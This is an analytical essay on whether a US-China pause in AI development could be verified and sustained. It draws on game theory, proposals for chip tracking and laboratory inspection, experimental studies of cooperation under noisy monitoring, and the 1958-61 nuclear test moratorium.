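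The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. But as the leader pulls ahead, the laggard becomes less of a threat, and the leader may eventually have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will race while it still has a chance, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying sooner. The same reasoning can extend back to the first round, so the arrangement may never begin. A single large payment at the start is no better, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

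Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that aimed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for accepting international verification. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, but also that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

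The comparison between sharing and paying changes if both sides pause. In the model, only the laggard stops. The leader continues towards transformative AI, so it always has something new to share. If the leader also stopped, each transfer would narrow the gap until the leader had nothing left to share. Payments would become more dependable, because the leader would no longer be pulling away and would have the same reason to pay in every round.

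## What can be observed of American and Chinese AI programmes

In arguments about a pause between the United States and China, the United States is usually the open rival. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes the common version of the claim, which is that even if the United States slowed its own AI development, it could not make sure that China was doing the same, so it would have to keep racing.

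The table divides the claim by activity. Its entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Activity | Washington's view of China | Beijing's view of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Building large data centres | Broad outline | Broad outline, with more public records |
| Acquiring chips | Good for American chips, poorer for Chinese ones | Fair, from company accounts |
| Methods used by companies | Good where companies publish | Good if leaks and theft are as common as alleged |
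| What a known data centre is computing | Poor | Poor, except through spies |
| Classified projects | Poor | Poor |

### Companies that publish and leak

American companies publish less about their AI models than they once did. In 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, training and data of GPT-3 in detail, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld these details. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model for anyone to download and reported how many chip-hours the training had taken. On these examples alone, the United States would be the harder rival to monitor. However, publications are a poor way to detect a secret advance early, because companies choose what to publish and do so after training has finished.

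Companies have less control over leaks. Choussat and Khoja write that staff move constantly between the leading laboratories, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal messaging systems. They think a foreign state could obtain most of a laboratory's secrets through insiders or cyberattacks, and single out Chinese nationals at American laboratories as people a state might bribe or coerce. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft already strain relations between the two countries.

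If these accounts are right, Beijing can observe American companies fairly well, but Washington does not know how much Beijing observes. An American company penetrated by spies is therefore under private monitoring, and is not an open rival in the sense used in the running example.

Some evidence suggests that Washington sees less of China's AI work than it would like. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. However, the officials were arguing for the talks, so they had a reason to stress what Washington could learn.

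Courts and newspapers also make an American breach harder to keep secret for many years than a Chinese one, because lawsuits can expose internal records and reporters can publish what former employees tell them. But a document that surfaces three years later may come after the response window has closed. The UN brief notes that the United States, China and the European Union all have laws or initiatives under which AI developers report on their systems, but such reports mainly help a government monitor its own companies and do little to help a foreign observer.

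### Chips, buildings and secret projects

Large data centres are easy to detect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say that states can learn broadly what other states are doing without their cooperation, including how they invest in computing and power supply, but cannot reliably learn in detail what they are computing. This limit applies to any state, so it is evidence against calling the United States open.

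Chip sales give Washington another source of evidence, but its own policy is making them less useful. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chips, for which American suppliers have no sales records. New American restrictions also cover foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, and some of that work may move to sites in China that are harder for outsiders to observe.

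Export controls can also make monitoring easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that controls concentrate AI computing in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to accept monitoring. Controls plausibly reduce the number of places to monitor while making one of the most important places harder to observe.

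The case for American openness is weakest for classified projects, whose staff cannot publish and may go to prison for talking about their work. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive work, and that a future treaty may have to govern even that. A classified American project would be as hard for China to observe as a classified Chinese project would be for the United States.

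A rival is open in the strict sense if the other side observes its actions reliably and at once. Neither the United States nor China is open in this sense about what its data centres compute. The United States is more open in a weaker sense, because more people there can eventually expose a breach. Gan's original game, in which either side can cheat in secret, may therefore fit the two countries better than the version with only one closed rival.

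The United States would become the closed rival if Washington moved frontier development into classified facilities while Chinese companies went on publishing. A smaller change, such as American companies keeping their best models for internal use, could have a similar effect. How open each country is also depends on what the agreement restricts. Both would be fairly open under a ban on building very large data centres but closed under a ban on a particular training method.

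### What each kind of check can see

Cooperation can change what each side is able to observe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A country that wants to cheat will cheat wherever it is easier to do so. If inspectors would detect 90 per cent of advances at declared sites but only 10 per cent elsewhere, deterrence depends on the 10 per cent rate.

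The timings in the table follow from how each method works. They are not measured delays.

| Method | What it observes | How soon | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where chips are | Continuously with location devices, or at each count | Both sides, if they share the register |
| Inspection of declared data centres | How many chips are there and, with access to records, what they ran | At each visit, or continuously by camera | Both sides, if inspectors share their findings |
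| Devices in or beside the chips | What the chips are computing | Potentially almost at once | Both sides, if the devices report to both |
| Resident auditors | Research plans, records and training jobs | While the work is under way | The auditors first |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know, including undeclared work | When somebody speaks | The watching side |
| National intelligence | Anything its sources can reach | Unpredictably | The watching side |

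Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and monitors can watch the supply chain. The two sides would first locate the existing chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories. Inspectors could then watch the chips with cameras, or the two sides could estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Inspectors could start now, but the location checks need better security first.

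Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose an agreement that relies on chip tracking. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The coalition could use tracking to locate the chips, but it would need other methods to find out what the chips were being used for.

One of those methods is compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the checks account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needed 5 million would take almost 14 months at that rate. But twenty such sites would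 together have enough unexplained hours in three weeks, so inspectors have to judge the total for the whole country rather than each site separately.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers ways to check that computers are only running finished models and not training new ones. To be confident that these checks would slow training substantially, its author would want at least one demanding safeguard, such as a proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation or a memory wipe every few minutes. The author knew of no prototype that met these standards.

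Hardware could provide the most detail. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The features inside chips would reveal the most, but a country may not trust a rival's supplier to build them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding this problem by controlling how information moves around the data centre, so that the two sides would not have to trust the same chips.

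Such devices could also come close to the theory's ideal of public monitoring. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing it the data. Both countries would then know the same result, and the inspected country would reveal little else.

These methods are not yet ready. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of a hardware guarantee in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, expect that states could get round the hardware layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. These estimates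 cover how long the tools will take to build, and give little indication of how quickly a finished tool would expose a breach.

The delay weakens the case that hardware guarantees would stabilise an agreement, because that case relied on nearly real-time checks. A pause signed before the devices existed would have to use slower checks.

### People as sources

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

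Baker and colleagues have in mind whistleblowing that is narrow in scope and not public. The closed rival would not learn what a whistleblower had reported, so tips would be private to the open rival, which might ignore them, invent them or be unable to reveal them. A treaty could reduce the problem by letting the open rival request an inspection without explaining why. The tip would stay secret, but both sides would see what the inspectors found.

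Both sides would also see a refusal to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that states could agree to treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself and to presume that it hides a worse one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This gives the open rival a clear, immediate signal, but it can be wrong. Under such a rule, Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 war would have raised a false alarm.

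Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: the three kinds of hardware, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They describe the layers as largely independent, so several weak ones could add up to a strong system. How the two sides combine them makes a large difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that each layer has a 15 per cent chance per round of detecting an advance and a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. With the running example's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a single layer just fails to deter an advance, because it would need a detection rate of 15.1 per cent.

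| Rule for sounding the alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average payoff, best shared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of six layers | 62% | 11.4% | 2.55 |
| At least two of six layers | 22% | 0.6% | 2.95 |

Waiting for a second layer to confirm an advance misses most advances that the first rule would catch, but both sides do better because they rarely punish an innocent rival. This result depends on the layers making independent errors. If the same false rumour reached a whistleblower programme and an intelligence service, both would wrongly report an advance.

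Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the options differently in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They start from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, then discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. The group includes Chinese and Western scholars, which matters because each side may suspect tools that the other designed. They conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

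### Auditors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja think the two countries do not need to wait for any of this technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, company messages, work records, code and data on chip use. AI companies already record most of this for their own purposes, so the inspectors could use the existing systems, and AI agents could search the records for possible violations.

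Inspections would allow finer rules than a limit on chips. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they serve research into new capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop agents from starting training runs. They could also see which skills a company was teaching its models after the initial training, and permit work on safety or medicine while forbidding the rest.

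Harack and colleagues say that such rules cannot be verified today, while Choussat and Khoja say they can. They disagree mostly about secrecy. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that verification must protect even very sensitive uses of AI. Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that the loss would be small because states can already steal them. Scher and Thiergart take a middle position because they think greater physical access can often replace missing technology.

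Choussat and Khoja expect that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would leak to its rival through theft, and the rival would catch up on methods. If so, a secret lead would be worth less, and the temptation to break a pause would be smaller than in models with a permanent winner, though they only partly draw this conclusion. The risk of theft would not deter a government that believed its own secrets were safe.

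Resident auditors also have an advantage over a spy with the same information. If they find evidence of a forbidden run in a company's records, they can show it to the host government without exposing a secret source.

The inspectors would see only the companies they were allowed to enter. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja propose auditing the main chip suppliers, comparing the number of chips produced with the number declared, and using satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. They argue that chip production is so concentrated and so hard to hide that these checks would give high confidence. But the suppliers of chips made in China are Chinese companies, so the audit would need as much access to factories there as to laboratories. Choussat and Khoja compare unapproved training under inspection to getting a plane off a runway without the controller noticing,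 but give no detection rate or delay for either laboratory inspections or the search for hidden projects.

The supply chain for AI chips is fragile, so the United States or China could respond to cheating by restricting exports or disrupting suppliers to slow the other down. This could help where both sides know that a race would be too dangerous to resume, because a country could punish a breach without speeding up its own development. The threat would weaken as China learned to make its own chips, and an attack on suppliers could start a wider conflict.

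### Plan A and the hidden projects

The most detailed plan for a long slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Computing power continues to grow, but the two governments try to hold back improvements in algorithms, which determine how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power.

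In the online discussion of the plan, one commenter objected that limits on giant data centres would not be enough, because researchers who could still communicate freely might discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan is also meant to slow such discoveries, and one estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

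The objection matters for monitoring because chip tracking always leaves some computers unaccounted for. Suppose a dangerous training run needs ten times as much computing power as the trackers have missed. The missing computers will be enough after about 3.3 years if better methods halve the requirement every year, or about 6.6 years if they halve it every two years. A register that was accurate enough when the two sides signed could therefore become inadequate, even if no more chips went missing.

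The commenter wanted research to be shared only with people who have security clearance, and wanted Chinese officials and researchers stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The plan would instead make the ideas themselves public. One of its defenders thought restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to a stricter version with enough political support.

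Another participant asked what would hold such an agreement together once an extremely efficient method existed. Both governments would know of the method through their observers, and the participant thought both could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders had. Each could then secretly run many superintelligent systems. As one possible answer, the participant suggested that both governments might fear losing control of the systems so much that neither would run them even if it could do so unseen. In that case, a hidden rival's static best reply is to pause. The participant noted that this requires much more conviction than an agreement with working verification. The first commenter defended the restrictions as a way to gain time before such a method existed, and did not claim to know how to keep the agreement stable once it did.

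According to another commenter, the plan's authors expect the treaty to collapse eventually and want to use the time before then for safety research. That expectation need not ruin the treaty, as long as the governments cannot tell when the end is near.

Another proposal in the discussion would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. Its supporter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. It would mainly restrict the activity that outsiders can observe best, but it would fail sooner if the first commenter was right about efficient methods.

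### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The two governments have not come close to any of these plans. They agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement.

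President Xi's visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). The two governments did establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official statements are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

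The channel was still under development in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent described it as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the governments planned to share good testing practices.

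Each government decides what to report about its own systems through an incident channel, so the channel does not monitor compliance. A government that was secretly breaking a pause would not report it. But the channel could still help during a pause if it was unclear whether an alarm had sounded. The open rival could quickly present its evidence and the closed rival could answer, which would help the two sides agree.

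Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what this meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. Bessent reported a more definite result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not restrict its development. Harack and colleagues also consider rules on AI weapons among the hardest to verify, and see only limited prospects of doing so even after five years of work.

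By early December the two governments had announced no limit on AI development and no system for verifying one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Trump has said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

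## How people play when they observe each other badly

The theory of alarms and private signals describes rivals who work out every consequence of their actions. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when the evidence about a partner may be wrong. In a typical session, students at separate computers play a prisoner's dilemma in which the two actions have neutral names. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game continues, and the probability that it does takes the place of the discount factor. When a game ends, each student starts a new one with a different partner.

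### Cooperation as the signal fades

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports an experiment with 240 students at Ohio State University. Players earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the partner 15. After each round, both players saw the same number, and there was a 0.9 chance of another round. One player's defection lowered the number by 2 on average, but random noise also moved it up or down. Players learned their payoffs only when the game ended, so, as in the running example, they could not infer cheating from their losses.

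The table shows payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent (mutual defection) to 100 per cent (mutual cooperation). The middle column gives the highest payoff players could get in an equilibrium that treats them alike.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best equilibrium | What students achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal at all | 0% | 27% |

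Payoffs fell with each increase in noise, but much less than the theory predicts. In the last row, where neither player could see anything the other did, the theory allows no cooperation, yet the students still obtained about a quarter of the possible gain. Some of this probably came from a willingness to cooperate with strangers regardless of the future, since students who changed partners after every round achieved 42 per cent.

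In the first game, average payoffs were almost the same at every noise level. By the third game, with experience, they had risen at noise levels where an equilibrium could support cooperation and fallen at levels where none could.

### Slow to anger

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added noise to players' actions rather than to their observations. Its 384 subjects at Harvard had a 7/8 chance of playing another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. In most versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Both players saw the resulting actions, but neither knew whether the other's action was intended.

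| Benefit to the partner | Choices reversed | Cooperation | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 32% | under 30% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% |

When the benefit was 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium. When the benefit was 4, the temptation to defect relative to the gain from cooperating was the same as in the pause game, and subjects cooperated about half the time.

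The last column measures leniency, or letting a first offence pass. Subjects were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many wrote afterwards that they had assumed it was one. They also sometimes forgave, returning to cooperation after punishing. With a benefit of 8, they did so in 19 per cent of the relevant rounds when there were no errors, and in 47 per cent when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen. Wherever a cooperative equilibrium existed, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication of the experiment on its *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page.

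Noise can make leniency part of an equilibrium. One common strategy was to cooperate until defections had occurred in two consecutive rounds and then defect for ever. If there are no errors, a partner can defect once against this strategy at no risk, but when errors happen, even the first defection is risky because an accidental defection in the next round may end cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, with a benefit of 8, the strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 per cent.

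The same leniency would fail in the running example. Suppose both rivals start racing permanently only after alarms in two consecutive rounds. A secret advance after a round without an alarm gains the closed rival 2 and adds only about 0.2 to its expected losses, because the alarm misses 70 per cent of advances and a second alarm rarely follows the first. The Harvard subjects could be lenient because a deliberate defection showed up seven times in eight and the temptation in that version was only a third as large.

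Another popular strategy was to defect once after the partner had defected twice in a row, then return to cooperation if the partner did. A partner can exploit this strategy by defecting every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues included such an alternating strategy in their estimates and found no significant share of subjects using it. A government whose analysts study the other side's responses would be more likely to notice the opportunity.

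### Acting on a private signal

The strongest theoretical prediction about private signals is that a player who is certain of the partner's cooperation should ignore a bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues tested how people respond by changing only who saw the signals. After each round, their 206 subjects at New York University had a 0.9 chance of playing another. On average, players earned 42.2 points each when both cooperated and 19.8 each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector averaged 50.2 points and the partner 11.8. In the two noisy versions, each signal was wrong one time in ten.

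| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Private monitoring harmed cooperation far less than the theory would suggest. Over all rounds, cooperation was no lower under private monitoring than under perfect monitoring, and although it was lower than under public monitoring, the difference was not statistically significant. Partners also chose the same action surprisingly often, in 66 per cent of rounds under private monitoring compared with 71 per cent under public monitoring.

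Subjects who had cooperated and then received a private bad signal defected in the next round more than half the time. This was often reasonable because many partners were defecting. Only 61 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round, so a bad signal about that round was correct about 85 per cent of the time. Theorists have to build constant doubt into their equilibria, but it already existed in the laboratory because an estimated 27 per cent of subjects under private monitoring always defected.

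Later in a game, a bad signal could easily be false. Partners who had just cooperated and seen a good signal cooperated again 92 per cent of the time, so a bad signal about one of them would be right only about 44 per cent of the time. Subjects seem to have allowed for this by looking further back. The most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring, which an estimated 20 per cent used, was to keep a running tally of good and bad signals and defect only while the tally was negative. This resembles reviewing a long record, but the tally stopped at two in either direction, so a long run of good signals counted for little more than a short one.

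The result may depend on the payoffs. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later experiment that varied them, found that public signals led to more cooperation than private ones only when cooperation was costly relative to its benefit. The temptation to defect is almost three times as large in the pause game as in Aoyagi and colleagues' game, so secrecy might harm a pause more than we would expect from their averages.

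### Better evidence and harsher punishment

In equilibria that use only the latest private signal, a player must respond more strongly when signals are less accurate, or the other player would gain by cheating, but in practice people respond less strongly.

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, gave 108 students in Tokyo private signals of their partner's choices that were right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. After each round, the chance of another was 29/30. Each player earned 60 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 70 and the partner 5. The cooperation rate was 67 per cent with the more accurate signals and 36 per cent with the less accurate ones.

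| | 90% accurate | 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after a good signal | 85% | 44% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 34% | 27% |
| Difference | 51 points | 17 points |
| Difference the equilibrium requires | 24 points | 94 points |

In this game, cooperating always lowers a player's score by 10 points in the current round. When signals were accurate, it gained a student about 22 points in the next round, because the partner became more likely to cooperate. When signals were inaccurate, it gained less than 2 points, so a player who understood this would have defected in every round. If governments behave similarly, a poor alarm will deter even less than the earlier calculations suggest, because those assume that the open rival responds as strongly as deterrence requires.

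Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of their subjects responded to the latest signal partly at random, so a bad signal made defection more likely but not certain. Fudenberg and colleagues and Aoyagi and colleagues attribute leniency mainly to strategies that wait for several bad signals before defecting. A closed rival that could see the bad signals could cheat safely up to a fixed allowance against a strategy that waits, whereas every advance would carry some risk against a random response.

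Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, compared signals that could only raise suspicion of a defection with signals that could prove one. They recruited 144 students in Konstanz and analysed the choices of 136. The chance of another round was 0.8. Each signal was wrong one time in five, and both players saw both signals. Mutual cooperation paid 26 each on average, mutual defection 16, and a lone defection 34 to the defector and 8 to the partner. In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if the players had chosen the same action, so a cooperator who saw a mismatch knew that the partner had defected. A mismatch followed 68 per cent of lone defections.

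Matching signals detect defections better than independent ones, but they did not increase cooperation, which averaged 78 per cent with matching signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. When cooperators saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves, 79 per cent kept cooperating if the signals were independent, compared with only 33 per cent if the signals were matching, where this pair proved a defection. Some subjects defected even though the threat of certain punishment should have deterred them, and cooperation then often ended for good. Over the first five rounds of later games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with matching signals and by 9 with independent ones.

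People seemed less likely to retaliate against a proven defection when recognising the proof took some reasoning. When the signal about the partner was good and the signal about the cooperator was bad, the mismatch was just as conclusive, yet 83 per cent kept cooperating. This combination of signals was too rare for the figure to be precise.

All the pairs in Konstanz could chat for two minutes before each game, which may explain why they cooperated so much. Most proposed mutual cooperation. With independent signals, they didn't try to agree on a punishment, and even with matching signals they hardly ever discussed what to do if the signals differed. Diplomats would make the same omission if they agreed to a pause without settling how to respond to an alarm.

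Quick responses may also lose their value. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing their output in a market with noisy prices. Reacting quickly no longer helped players collude, which fits the earlier finding that faster moves can make cooperation harder when players have less evidence for each move.

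### Noise on one side only

We found no experiment in which only one player's actions were hard to observe, although one may exist. All the designs above apply the same noise to both players.

These experiments can still show how people respond to a bad signal that may be false, which is the open rival's problem, and whether people cheat when they might escape notice, which is the closed rival's. But every subject faces both problems at once, so a cooperation rate cannot show which one caused an agreement to break down. Subjects may also be lenient partly out of sympathy, because they know their own cooperation may look like defection. The open rival lacks this reason for leniency, since nobody will mistake its pause for an advance, and may therefore be quicker to punish.

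One-sided noise could also help cooperation. When an open rival punishes, the closed rival sees it at once and knows it hasn't misread the move. In the two-sided experiments, one false signal can lead to a defection that the partner sees imperfectly and answers with another. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by repeating Aoyagi and colleagues' private version with one of the two signals exact.

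Outside monitors have had a weak effect in the laboratory. In *Tit for Others' Tat*, players learned nothing about their own partner's choices, but another pair saw those choices and could respond in its own game. This only partly made up for the lack of direct observation. However, the observers could punish only indirectly, whereas an inspectorate that reported to the open rival would let that rival punish directly.

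### From students to states

A Harvard subject who cooperated with a defector lost about seven cents in a session that paid about $22. However badly a game went, the student soon started again with a new partner. A government that paused while its rival advanced might never recover its position. The students also took 1.3 seconds on average to make a decision, whereas a government's decision would involve ministries, intelligence agencies and a legislature that could disagree about what an alarm meant.

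Larger stakes could push behaviour either way. A government might act on a single doubtful alarm because it fears permanent defeat, or overlook several because it fears an uncontrolled race. The experiments don't show which is more likely, and they don't justify applying a figure such as 46 or 79 per cent to a treaty. The comparisons within each experiment are somewhat more useful. People responded more weakly to poor signals than to good ones, even though their incentives favoured the reverse, and governments may do the same.

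Most of the published figures also come from practised players. Aoyagi and Fréchette left out the first two games when they compared payoffs with the theory, and Fudenberg and colleagues used only the last four. Rivals attempting their first pause would have no such practice, so they would be closer to the Ohio students in their first game, who had not yet learned how much signal quality mattered.

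## Arms agreements in which one side could hide

During the Cold War, the United States repeatedly had to decide whether to give up a weapon when the Soviet Union, which could close whole regions to foreigners, promised to do the same. Three cases suit the theory because the United States could monitor Soviet compliance much better in some than in others. The United States could detect a large nuclear explosion but not the preparations for one. It saw almost nothing of Soviet work on biological weapons. Its satellites photographed an illegal Soviet radar years before the radar was due to operate.

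### The nuclear test moratorium

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. As Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to study how to police a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. On 31 October the three governments began talks on a permanent ban.

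The talks never produced the control posts, and the moratorium loosened. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, though he continued to hold off. A few days later, Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did.

Each side had to rely on its own instruments and spies, which would detect a large explosion in the open air almost at once but could mistake a small underground one for an earthquake. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told President Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". Brown (1961), in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, wrote that the evidence could not show whether the Soviet Union had been testing secretly, so it seemed prudent to assume that it might have been. This was a fair reading, but the signal was so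 weak that the same assumption would have been just as fair after ten more years without a detected test. The list of tests Russia published in 1996 shows none during the period, but it cannot settle the matter because the inspected side compiled it.

The United States, the open side, also conducted secret experiments during the moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* describes work at Los Alamos in which small assemblies of nuclear material sometimes released a slight amount of fission energy. The work was meant to make existing weapons safer. Whether such an experiment counted as a nuclear test depended on how one defined a test.

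The Soviet Union certainly hid its preparations for new tests. On 30 August 1961, Washington time, it announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. American officials had some warning. Their negotiators had reported in April that the Soviet side was not budging on any point, according to one State Department *Editorial Note*. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that officials learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence and began drafting a reply. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), American analysts judged that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, after many months of contingency work at the test sites.

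None of that work broke the moratorium, which covered only explosions, so the Soviet Union could build up a head start while complying. Once it resumed testing, it carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. Kennedy wanted to answer with an explosion larger than the first Soviet one, but the Atomic Energy Commission could not arrange a large test so quickly. The first American test, on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American atmospheric tests did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones.

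Even so, the American response came in time. According to the September estimate, new designs were very unlikely to become working weapons within a few months. In December, American and British experts judged that the United States still had the overall nuclear advantage, but that the Soviet Union could take it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. By that judgement, the United States had at least two years to respond, and it took eight months.

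The moratorium therefore collapsed even though a large breach was certain to be detected and the other side could respond. A likely explanation is that neither side expected it to last. American analysts thought that in early 1961 Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing soon and take the blame. That expectation was not far wrong, since at the start of August Kennedy told his advisers, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. Bundy (1961), in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, reported that the real choice was between resuming in early 1962 and resuming a year or two later. A rival that expects the agreement to end anyway has a low δ and loses little by ending it first. The Berlin crisis also gave Khrushchev a reason to display his strength. This account of Soviet motives is largely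 American guesswork, but it explains the collapse without any failure of detection.

After Moscow announced on the radio that it would resume nuclear testing, Kennedy promised in his broadcast address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But inspectors sent to investigate suspicious tremors would not have prevented the resumption. They would have needed access to the test sites to look for preparations.

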